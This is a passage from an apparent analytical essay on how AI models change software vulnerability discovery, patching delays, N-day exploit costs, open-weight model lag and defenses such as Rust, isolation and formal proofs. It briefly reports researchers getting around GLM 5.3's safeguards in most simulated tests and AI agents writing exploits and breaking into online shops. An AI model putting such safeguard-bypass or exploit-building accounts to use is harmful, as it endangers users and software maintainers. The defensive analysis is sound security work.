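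All these figures predate AI agents. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed several severe memory flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who found them at the security company Wiz, reports that at least one affects every PHP version of the past decade. The Hacker News names Calif and OpenAI as other finders. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, after it had gone unfixed for years.

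One famous case of a bug being found more than once doesn't show that this now happens more often. At RAND's old rate, about one flaw in 150 would have a second finder within six weeks. That would be about 600 of the nearly 90,000 flaws recorded in 2026, and a few of those would have a third finder as well.

A new Linux kernel rule is better evidence, because the maintainers who made it see many bug reports. They now ask anyone who finds a bug with an AI model to treat the bug as already public, which makes sense only if they expect others to find it soon.

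The AI searches described earlier also suggest more overlap than RAND found. About a third of the 948 kernel flaws in OpenAI's run were already under public discussion. If the overlap were random, public discussions would have covered about a third of all the kernel flaws such a search could find. The real share is probably smaller, since everyone tends to find the easy ones first. On the Windows test, GPT-6 Sol's eleven runs found an average of 29 bugs each and 125 different bugs altogether, which implies that two runs shared at least 16% of their bugs on average. That is low for the same model searching the same code, and two sides using different models may well share less.

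### What a defender gains at 10% and 60% overlap

Suppose an attacker has found ten usable flaws in a program. The defender then searches the program and fixes every flaw they find. Overlap here means the chance that the defender finds a given one of the attacker's flaws.

| | 10% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the attacker has left, on average | 9 | 4 |
| Chance that all ten are gone | 1 in 10 billion | 0.6% |
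| Chance that all are gone if the attacker had only three | 0.1% | 22% |
| Flaws the attacker must find to have ten left | 11 | 25 |
| Searches until fewer than one is left, on average | 22 | 3 |

If the defender's search catches 10% of the attacker's flaws, it barely affects this attacker. At 60%, it eliminates most of the flaws the attacker paid for, but an attacker who started with ten almost always has one that still works. A single search disarms only an attacker who started with very few. The last row assumes that each new search catches the same share of the remaining flaws. In practice, flaws that survive the first search are harder to find, so the defender would need more searches or a better model.

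Overlap also makes it more expensive for attackers to stay ahead. An attacker who wants ten usable flaws has to find 14 more at 60% overlap than at 10%. If each doubling of the search finds five new flaws, that takes about seven times as much searching. A rich attacker can afford this more easily than a criminal can, but the defender imposes the cost without matching the attacker's budget.

But high overlap also means that an attacker may find a flaw at about the same time as a friendly researcher, before a fix is ready. Details of the PHP flaw leaked a day before the fix came out, and attackers were already trying to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date.

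Publishing a fix also does some harm of its own, by turning the flaw into an N-day. Rescorla compared this harm with the harm of saying nothing. If the finder keeps quiet and an attacker later rediscovers the flaw, the victims suffer a period of secret attacks as well as the attacks that follow publication. Publishing is better when

p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. At p = 10%, publishing reduces the total damage only if the secret attacks would do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. At p = 60%, they need to do only two-thirds as much.

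Rescorla thought that p, the chance of rediscovery, was small and concluded that routine bug hunting might not be worth the effort. AI models make rediscovery easier, so his formula now gives a stronger case for finding and fixing bugs than it did in 2004. The case for publishing is also stronger when users install fixes quickly, because that reduces the damage done after a bug becomes public.

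## Getting fixes written and installed when money is short

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users install the fix. If the volunteer who maintains a photo software library hears about a flaw in January, a hospital that uses the library could still be open to attack in June. AI has sped up the search for vulnerabilities, but the hospital spends most of those months waiting for people to write, test, release and install the fix.

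### From report to release

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports, passes them to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many vendors probably time their fixes to the deadline. Chrome's median for outside reports was shorter, at 36 to 45 days in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that credited an AI system.

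The Zero Day Initiative figures suggest that the surge in findings hasn't slowed vendors' work on ordinary reports. They leave out reports that vendors never fixed, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The latest quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

A wait of three or four months for a fix was fairly safe when two people rarely found the same flaw. At RAND's old rate of 5.7% a year, fewer than 2% of flaws would have a second finder within 105 days. If 60% of flaws had a second finder within a year, about 23% would have one within 105 days.

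Many reports never lead to a fix at all, or haven't yet:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI bug-finding system | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, a fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
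| Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent, through the bounty site HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Lbath and colleagues call Big Sleep, Project Zero and FuzzingBrain curated programs because they send outside maintainers a limited number of selected reports. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of those reports, but only 5% to 26% of the reports that arrived in bulk (the last five rows). OSS-Fuzz belongs to neither group because projects build it into their own work.

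The comparison is unfair to the bulk senders, because some of their reports are recent and Project Zero looks for serious bugs that maintainers can hardly ignore. The low rate for syzbot also predates AI agents. Still, if these shares held, 100 reports of Project Zero's quality would produce 93 fixes, while 1,000 of Anthropic's direct reports would produce 51. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for review and patches before more findings.

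Sending a patch with the report seems to help. Maintainers merged 69% of Patch the Planet's patches, although the program may have written patches mainly for the easier bugs. A merged patch may also not fully remove the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't.

### From release to installation

Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Verizon also found that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. Releasing a fix takes about 105 days and installing it takes 43, for a total of roughly five months, although medians can't strictly be added.

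Some of this delay is sensible. Companies test patches to avoid crashes, and many patches require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026). Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automatic security updates to the libraries that open-source projects use, in which 3% of the updates broke the build. At that rate, a firm that received 50 such updates a month would have to repair one or two failures. A hospital can't restart a patient monitor whenever its maker releases new software, and some medical and industrial devices accept updates only from the manufacturer, during fixed maintenance periods.

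Automatic updates remove the decision to install a fix and much of the labor. In measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, taken before AI agents, silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. The gain is useful but smaller than one might expect, perhaps because a downloaded update often does nothing until someone restarts the program.

### What a fix gives away

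A public fix shows attackers where to look. Suppose the volunteer enlarges the slot that holds the caption length. Anyone who compares the old and new code can see which line changed and work out that a very long caption used to pass the check. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but the changed code is public from the start.

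Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it turned eight of them into working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour. Mozilla released these fixes to users a median of 19 days after publishing them in its code.

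The same model produced eight exploits from 21 Windows fixes, without source code, for a total of $15,700. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11. However, both the Firefox and Windows exploits were partial attacks. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows exploits required access to an ordinary account on the machine.

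Ament and colleagues built the complete $1,000 attack with the open-weight GLM 5.3, and it worked against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Preparation and experiments had cost more than $100,000, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay nearly $18,000 per release, with that cost spread over six releases. A later attacker could copy some of the preparation and pay much less.

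The attacks on the newest versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, to get past Firefox's protections. Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and those attacks failed. A better model might succeed, but the failure shows that a published fix doesn't always lead to a cheap attack.

When attackers write exploits faster, exposure rises most at companies that patch quickly. If a slow company patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 27 days and attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, 70% of its machines are still unpatched when the exploit is ready. If attackers need only one day, 97% are. At a company that patches half of its remaining machines every three days, the share rises from 4% to 79%. The faster company is still much better off, because it has patched nearly all its machines after two weeks, but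 it can no longer expect to finish before the attack begins.

### Why the records show no speedup

Public data don't yet show attacks starting sooner after disclosure. Lbath and colleagues used a catalogue from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists vulnerabilities once there is reliable evidence of an attack. For vulnerabilities that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their public record, the median delay stayed between 2 and 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed by the day the record came out, with no trend.

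A quarter of listed flaws come under attack by the first day, so individual cases of quick attacks don't show that attacks have become faster. Digital Today describes two such cases, in which attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten.

According to the security company Mandiant, the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came on average a week before the patch. These figures seem to conflict with the flat record, but most of the fall happened before AI agents were finding real vulnerabilities. A few flaws attacked months before their patches can also pull the average below zero without changing the median.

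Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat record. Defenders may have absorbed more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use AI widely or in ways the catalogue captures. Sanabria favours something like the second explanation in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He had seen no rise in zero-day use by September and thinks criminals have little reason to develop new exploits while they can still exploit flaws that are years old.

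Timing is another likely reason. The 2026 figures cover only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, so they can't show what attackers did once they could download a model that turns fixes into exploits. The median is also already down to 2 to 5 days and can't fall much further, so more vulnerabilities under attack would be a better sign of change.

### Living on other people's spending

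A small firm pays for very little bug-finding itself. Microsoft, Apple and Google look for bugs in most of the software on its computers and send out the fixes. Much of the rest is open-source code that larger companies also use. A small state is in much the same position, except that it may also run tax or identity software that no other country uses.

Firms that use the same program can protect themselves much better by pooling their search budgets. If one firm spends $10,800 searching the program alone and an attacker spends $1 million, almost a hundred times as much, the two-budget formula gives the attacker 4.9 expected bugs at a yield per doubling of 0.75. If a thousand such firms each put $10,800 into a shared search, the attacker can expect only 0.1. Each firm gets this protection only if it installs the fixes.

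But a shared program is also more valuable to attack, because one exploit may work against all thousand firms. Suppose each firm is worth $10,000 to a criminal. Under the deterrence rule from the previous sections, a firm with its own program would need to spend $10,800 to make the search unprofitable. If the criminal can rob all thousand firms with one exploit, the pool needs to spend $10.8 million. That is still $10,800 per firm, so pooling saves the firms nothing in deterring this criminal.

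Pooled searching gets cheaper if users install fixes quickly. If the criminal can rob only 50 firms before the rest have updated, the prize is $500,000 and each firm's share of the necessary search falls to $540. Pooling also works better against a government that wants one particular target, because extra users don't make its prize more valuable.

The pool still has to attract contributions. If a dollar of searching saves a thousand equal firms $50 in total, the firm that pays gets back only five cents. Each firm is better off letting the others pay, but if they all do that, nobody searches. This is the free-rider problem. A company that would bear 5% of the total losses gets back $2.50 for the same dollar, so it has a reason to pay even if no one else does.

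A small firm benefits from free riding on fixes that others pay for, as long as a large company relies on the same code. Programs that no large company needs, such as a small clinic's appointment system, are at risk. Software maintained by a volunteer may also go unfunded despite having thousands of users, because each user assumes that someone else is paying.

Donations can cover part of the funding gap. In the personal blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn writes that companies, foundations, governments and charities took part in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, a similar program from OpenAI, but complains that both later became paid products. Z.ai has also searched open-source code and listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

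The low fix rates for bulk reports suggest that many projects already have more findings than they can handle. Paying a maintainer would probably protect more users than buying more tokens, at least until the backlog shrinks.

### How long a head start lasts

Defenders with early access to a model have four to seven months before attackers can download a similar one, according to AISI's July 2026 estimate. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Lee and Barry (2026) used a broader index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found a lag of six to seven months for GLM 5.3.

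Lbath and colleagues estimate the delay at 7.6 months across twelve security benchmarks, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 10. The delay was longer on real software. Open-weight systems took about 10 months to match the first system that found vulnerabilities without human help and got most of its reports right, and about 14 months to match the first whose reports were as accurate as an expert's. These two figures are upper limits, since a model may have an ability for months before anyone publishes a demonstration of it.

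The gap between open-weight and closed models may be shorter in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3.

The lag in one important ability, building browser exploits, was about four months. Mythos Preview became available to selected partners in April, and GLM 5.3 came out in August. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Closed models had improved by then. In a six-hour test that eWeek describes, GLM 5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and the newer Mythos 5 completed 247.

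In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals. Z.ai had tried to give defenders some warning by holding back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A typical company needs three times as long to install one critical patch.

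Even a four-month lead is shorter than the usual time needed to fix a flaw and install the fix. A defender who reported a flaw on the first day could expect a fix after about three and a half months, and a typical company would install it about six weeks later, after the open-weight model had arrived. A seven-month lead would leave about two months for searching. In early November, more than six months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent in the two groups above.

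Companies that search their own code can use the head start much better. Mozilla fixed 271 of Mythos Preview's findings in a single Firefox release in April, and Firefox updates itself. Lbath and colleagues found that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own products. Small users of those products benefit without access to the model. But a government with early access could spend the same months looking for flaws to use against other countries, and a small state outside these programs couldn't check whether that was happening.

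### How attackers get in

Attackers have used AI agents in real break-ins, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to them. The known cases point to cheap attacks on easy targets. In a campaign made public in September 2026, AI agents broke into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each, which is low enough to make even a very small shop worth attacking. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave vague instructions to two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let them find exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data. Neither case required the attacker to outspend a careful defender.

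In October 2026 there was a run of critical disclosures, including the PHP flaws, that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that defenders were responding as they should. The disclosures are evidence that there were more flaws to patch, but they don't measure how many organizations attackers broke into.

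If attackers mostly look for exposed services and old flaws, ordinary good practice should stop many of them, which is encouraging for defenders with little money. But the known cases include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a government using a secret flaw would try hard to avoid detection. Good practice also includes prompt patching, which most companies don't manage even for flaws already under attack. A small firm can turn on automatic updates for its laptops at almost no cost, but replacing an old server that no longer receives updates may cost more than it can afford.

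Even fixing every bug would not keep all attackers out, because an employee can still type a password into a fake login page. Sanabria notes that attackers already use AI to improve phishing messages and clone websites. But Hive Security reports that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in for attackers in Verizon's 2026 study, appearing in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. In Mandiant's investigations a year earlier, exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 33% of the cases where it could identify the route, stolen passwords for 16% and email phishing for 14%.

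Even if 31% of breaches exploit software flaws, perfect software would leave more than two-thirds of breaches untouched, and some attackers would switch to another route. Most attacks on software use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, so a small firm gains more from installing other people's fixes than from searching for new bugs. After that, it should probably buy a login method that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key. Lbath and colleagues also recommend phishing-resistant logins and giving each account only the access it needs, though they found no measurements of how much either reduces attacks.

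## Memory-safe languages, smaller attack surfaces and isolation

Patching fixes one vulnerability at a time. Defenders can also change software so that an attacker gains less from searching it, whatever bugs it contains. The volunteer could rewrite the photo library in a language that prevents the caption overflow. If nobody at the hospital reads captions, its staff could switch them off so that no photograph reaches the faulty line of code. Or the hospital could open photographs in an isolated process with no access to patient files, so an attacker would need a second bug to reach those files.

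### Languages that rule out the overflow

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin track the size of each space in memory and stop the program if a copy would run past the end. If the volunteer made the caption mistake in Rust, the false length could still wrap around and pass the check, but the copy would fail. An attacker could crash the program but not take it over. Memory safety doesn't help when a program's rules are wrong, as when a read-only user can create an administrator's login token.

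The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019, its developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

The memory-safety share of Android's vulnerabilities could fall from 76% to 24% with no drop in memory-safety flaws if the total number of vulnerabilities more than tripled. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell. Google had recorded 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the year, and it describes a large and continuing decline in their number. The count rose slightly in 2023 while the share kept falling, because people reported unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds that year. Vander Stoep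 gives no count for 2025, so part of that year's drop in share could come from a rise in other flaws.

Counts also depend on how hard people look. Flaws per line of code are a somewhat better measure. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust in 2025, and developers had found one memory-safety flaw in them, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a poor basis for an estimate, but even 1.1 per million, about the highest rate that fits the data, would be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A bigger problem is that people have searched the C and C++ code for much longer, and the comparison predates the AI searches of 2026. If developers had found only one in fifty of the flaws in the Rust code, the true rate would be 10 per million, still a hundred times lower than in C and C++.

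Six years of decline and a gap this large between the languages are hard to explain without the language change, but it may not be the only cause. Android's developers were also making the old code safer, and there was no comparable version of Android that kept using C++.

Even so, removing 76% of the bugs from a program that yields 0.75 bugs per doubling of budget would leave about 1.2 for an attacker with a hundred times the defender's budget to find, down from five. The real gain is probably larger, because Google has found that memory-safety flaws are more severe on average and easier to reach remotely than other kinds.

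### Can the old code stay?

Rewriting all of Android would be hugely expensive, and Google argues that it isn't necessary because old code gets safer as people find and fix its bugs. If vulnerabilities last λ years on average and disappear at a steady rate, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

With an average vulnerability lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, as in Google's simulation, new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With lifetimes from a large study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4. In the simulation, the code base doubles every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fall sharply by the end, even though the program contains more memory-unsafe code than at the start.

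The weakness in this argument is that the lifetimes come only from bugs that somebody found, so the average excludes any bug that nobody could find with the tools of 2022. At λ = 2.5, fewer than 2% of bugs should survive ten years, yet reports of severe bugs at least that old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in late 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues also caution that the strong evidence for memory-safe languages concerns new code. Leaving old C code in place was a reasonable choice in 2024, but it looks riskier now that attackers can search the code with AI.

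### Code that an attacker can't reach

The attack surface of a program is the code an attacker can reach. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2013 study that removed 50% to 85% of the Linux kernel's attack surface by tailoring the kernel to its intended use at compile time. Bugs are rarely spread evenly through code, so removing 85% of the attack surface can remove more or less than 85% of the bugs an attacker can reach. In the Windows test described earlier, three of the 12 programs contained 75% of the bugs, and all three read disk images. A company that blocked disk images would have avoided most of those bugs, while one that removed the other nine programs would have avoided only a quarter.

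Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that closing off code makes even unknown vulnerabilities less dangerous, whereas defenders learn nothing about the remaining vulnerabilities by fixing a critical one. His team at Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects totaling more than five million lines of code, and found 493 issues. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. Eleven of the projects were supposed to restrict functions to logged-in users, and all eleven unintentionally left code reachable without logging in.

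Some of the worst problems came from settings that conflicted with each other. Claude found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without warning, 94 of which turned off a security control. *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from four unrelated projects. An administrator could block a computer by name, but if another setting stopped the server from looking up names, the server compared the blocked name with a numerical address, found no match and let the computer in. In another program, a 21-year-old conflict between two settings had allowed anyone to connect to a server that was supposed to require a certificate.

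OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, is known for its careful design, but it contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum signature algorithm. Anyone could reach this code before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded the algorithm, because the server processed a key before checking whether it accepted that type. According to Lbath and colleagues, blocking this access reduces the code reachable before login by a fifth.

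A fifth is a modest gain, because an attacker can still search the other four-fifths. It was also hard to achieve. OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check earlier, but Claude then found two gaps in the fix, one of which let a client misstate the type of its key. Code can also become reachable again for good reasons. According to OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026), version 10.6p2 enabled a signature scheme in early November that combines ML-DSA-44 with an older algorithm, so servers that use the scheme presumably need some of the same code.

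Anthropic found no immediately exploitable flaws among the issues in code reachable before login, so the 493 issues aren't comparable with the bug counts from other AI searches. The project measured how much code became harder to reach, but nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented.

### When one bug isn't enough

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a remaining bug. Chrome's Site Isolation runs each website in its own process, so a malicious page that takes over its process still can't read the user's bank page in another. Lbath and colleagues count 94 Chrome bugs, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one site bypass its separation from another and that Site Isolation covers. Such reports fell from nine to two in six months. If the two counts cover equal periods, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 3% of the time. Researchers may also have stopped looking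 for these bugs once they became less useful.

The benefit of a second layer depends on whether its flaws are independent of the first layer's. Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 searching each company's software for a way in and succeeds at one company in ten, so each break-in costs $100,000 on average. Every company then adds an isolation layer, which the criminal can also break at one company in ten for $10,000. The criminal pays for the second search only after getting through the first layer, so the average cost rises to $11,000 per company. If the two layers' flaws are independent, the criminal breaks into only one company in a hundred, at an average cost of $1.1 million per break-in.

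Then suppose that both layers rely on the same operating system, and that at one company in 20 the first search finds a flaw there that breaks both. Each layer still fails at one company in ten overall. But the criminal now gets through both at 5.3% of companies:

| Defense | Chance of a break-in | Average cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | $100,000 |
| Two independent layers | 1% | $1.1 million |
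| Two layers that may share a flaw | 5.3% | $200,000 |

The second layer makes a break-in eleven times as expensive if the flaws are independent, but only twice as expensive if the layers may share a flaw. If a government wants one particular company's files, and each layer has a flaw the government can find, it pays for one search and then the other. The second layer then adds to the cost without multiplying it.

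Isolated processes on a Linux machine usually run on the same kernel, so they share its flaws. Some of the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI's model exploited might let an attacker escape an isolated process. This is a good reason to combine isolation with a smaller kernel, which leaves a trapped attacker less code to search for flaws.

Android's one Rust flaw was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. It came from code marked "unsafe", where programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust is marked this way. Android's memory allocator provided a second layer of protection by placing forbidden areas next to large blocks of memory. The overflow would have run into one of these areas and crashed the program, so an attacker couldn't have exploited it.

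### Three programs and a vote

Another way to get independent layers is to write the same program several times, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, but they tend to contain the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for a vote among three. That was 43% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. The share was 44% with five versions, and 27% when all three versions came from the same model.

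The versions were especially likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. Attackers often try such inputs, and the photo library's oversized caption is one of them.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found a larger benefit. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran each of 48 AI-written versions through a million random tests. At least two versions failed together in 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. These shared failures often occurred because the specification was difficult or ambiguous. But voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

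An attacker wouldn't choose inputs at random, though. Even a simple fuzzer would need only about 7,600 tries to make a group with 131 failures per million give a wrong answer. But an exploit that takes control of a program usually has to match that program's memory layout, so it probably wouldn't work on two different versions at once, although neither study measured this.

### What a small defender pays

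Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use, so it prefers to move to memory-safe languages gradually. A volunteer with a few thousand lines has less code to convert but nobody to share the work with. New code is easier to make safe. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and developers undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep suspects that the faster reviews are partly due to the team's growing experience with Rust. A volunteer who has only written C would have to learn Rust first.

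AI can do much of the translation. Lbath and colleagues found that published translations from C to safe Rust covered at most a few thousand lines, which is enough for a small library but far too little for an operating system. The two studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so today's models can probably handle much more. The volunteer would still have to check that the new version reads old photographs correctly, and would need to know how to maintain it. A translation that marks large parts of the code as unsafe would lose much of the benefit.

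Vander Stoep says the older protections built around C slowed programs substantially and took a lot of developers' time, and he hopes to recover some of that speed and time as the code gets safer. Rust's checks also take a little time, though Android uses Rust for work that needs the speed and control of C. Isolation needs memory for each extra process, and a three-way vote needs roughly three times the computing power.

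Removing code adds no runtime overhead, but some users may still need it. OpenSSH plans to drop support for old operating systems such as SCO OpenServer 5 and QNX 6 unless their users help build alternatives. A factory that still depends on one of these systems would have to help, replace the machine or stay on an old version of OpenSSH. Isolation is also hard to add to existing software, because engineers must work out what each component needs to access. Lbath and colleagues found no evaluation of AI agents doing this beyond single components.

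For most small defenders, the cheapest approach is to use software from developers who have already done this work. A clinic with up-to-date phones and browsers gets safer languages and isolation without paying for them separately. It can also switch off features it doesn't use, but the silent conflicts Claude found show that a careful administrator can make mistakes doing this without knowing it.

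### No test against an AI attacker

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defenses and rated only memory-safe languages "strong". That grade requires a security benefit in widely deployed software that was confirmed by a second organization or over several years, and that was reported by someone other than the defense's seller. They rated smaller attack surfaces and isolation "moderate" and independent versions "weak". As of November 2026, they had found no study that tested any of the 15 against an attacker using AI.

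AI agents broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, but AI attacks on Chrome costing about $100,000 failed. Neither test included a less protected version of the same target, so it is unclear how much the protections helped. Defenses that mainly make an attack tedious could lose much of their value, because an agent can do tedious work cheaply. A language that rules out a type of bug altogether should remain more effective.

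Suitable pairs of programs already exist. Chrome's developers have replaced the code that reads PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. A researcher could run the same agent on the old and new versions with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and count the vulnerabilities and working exploits it finds in each version. OpenSSH before and after its October change would make another pair.

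The most useful result would be how the gap between the two versions changes as the budget grows. If the safer version takes ten times as much money to break at every level, an attacker with a hundred times the defender's budget can still afford to break it. If each doubling of the budget also yields fewer exploits in the safer version, its advantage grows with the attacker's budget. Attacking two layers separately and then together would show whether their flaws are independent. If each layer fails 10% of the time, a combined failure rate near 1% would suggest independent flaws, while 5% would suggest a shared one.

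It takes about 100 attempts on each version to reliably tell a 10% success rate from a 1% rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardened network had a median cost of $168, so 200 attempts at that price would cost about $34,000.

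## Formally verified software: what proofs stop and what they leave open

Safer languages and isolation leave an attacker fewer vulnerabilities to find, and formal verification can rule out a particular kind entirely. A proof covers every possible input, so an attacker who spends a hundred times as much as the defender gains no advantage, provided the attack falls within the proof's scope and the proof's assumptions hold. When verified systems have failed, it has mostly been because the flaw was outside the proof's scope or an assumption was false.

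### Proving one bounds check

Take the part of the photo library that copies a caption into its space of 256 characters. In a corrected version, it might look like this:

```
if length > 256: stop
i = 0
while i < length:
    space[i] = caption[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification requires that, for every length from 0 to 4,294,967,295, the function writes only to positions 0 to 255 of the space. The proof has two cases. If the length is over 256, the function stops before writing anything. If it is 256 or less, the loop writes to position i only while i is smaller than the length. Since i starts at 0 and only goes up, every write goes to a position from 0 to 255.

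Those two cases cover 4.3 billion lengths. A tester could also try them all in about 72 minutes, at a million per second. But if the function depended on two such numbers, testing every combination at that rate would take about 585,000 years, while the proof might grow by a few lines.

The proof fails on the volunteer's original code. Passing the check there doesn't guarantee that the length is 256 or less, so the second case can't be proved. An engineer who looks for the reason will soon find the number that wraps around.

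For overflows of the caption space, the proof establishes that c in the two-budget formula is exactly zero, which no amount of searching could do. The ratio of the budgets therefore no longer matters for these overflows.

But this specification only covers writing. Suppose a file declares a caption of 200 characters but contains only ten. The function then reads 190 characters of whatever comes next in memory and stores them as part of the caption, where an attacker may be able to see them. Heartbleed worked in much the same way. The proof is still valid, because the function never wrote outside the space. The engineer has to think of this attack and add a second sentence to the specification to rule it out.

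### A kernel, a compiler and some cryptography

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A microkernel is a very small operating system core that keeps other programs apart and controls what each can access. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that the design and code took about two person-years and the proof about 20, including nine for general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of the kernel.

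The 2009 proof established seL4's functional correctness, which means its C code does what the specification requires for every input. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recounts later proofs that seL4 enforces its access rules, that information can't leak between programs in ways the rules forbid, and that the compiled machine code matches the C. Some of these proofs don't apply to every processor seL4 runs on.

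The second landmark is CompCert, a compiler for C. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a faulty one can introduce a vulnerability into a program whose source is correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source code allows. The first full version took about three person-years. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

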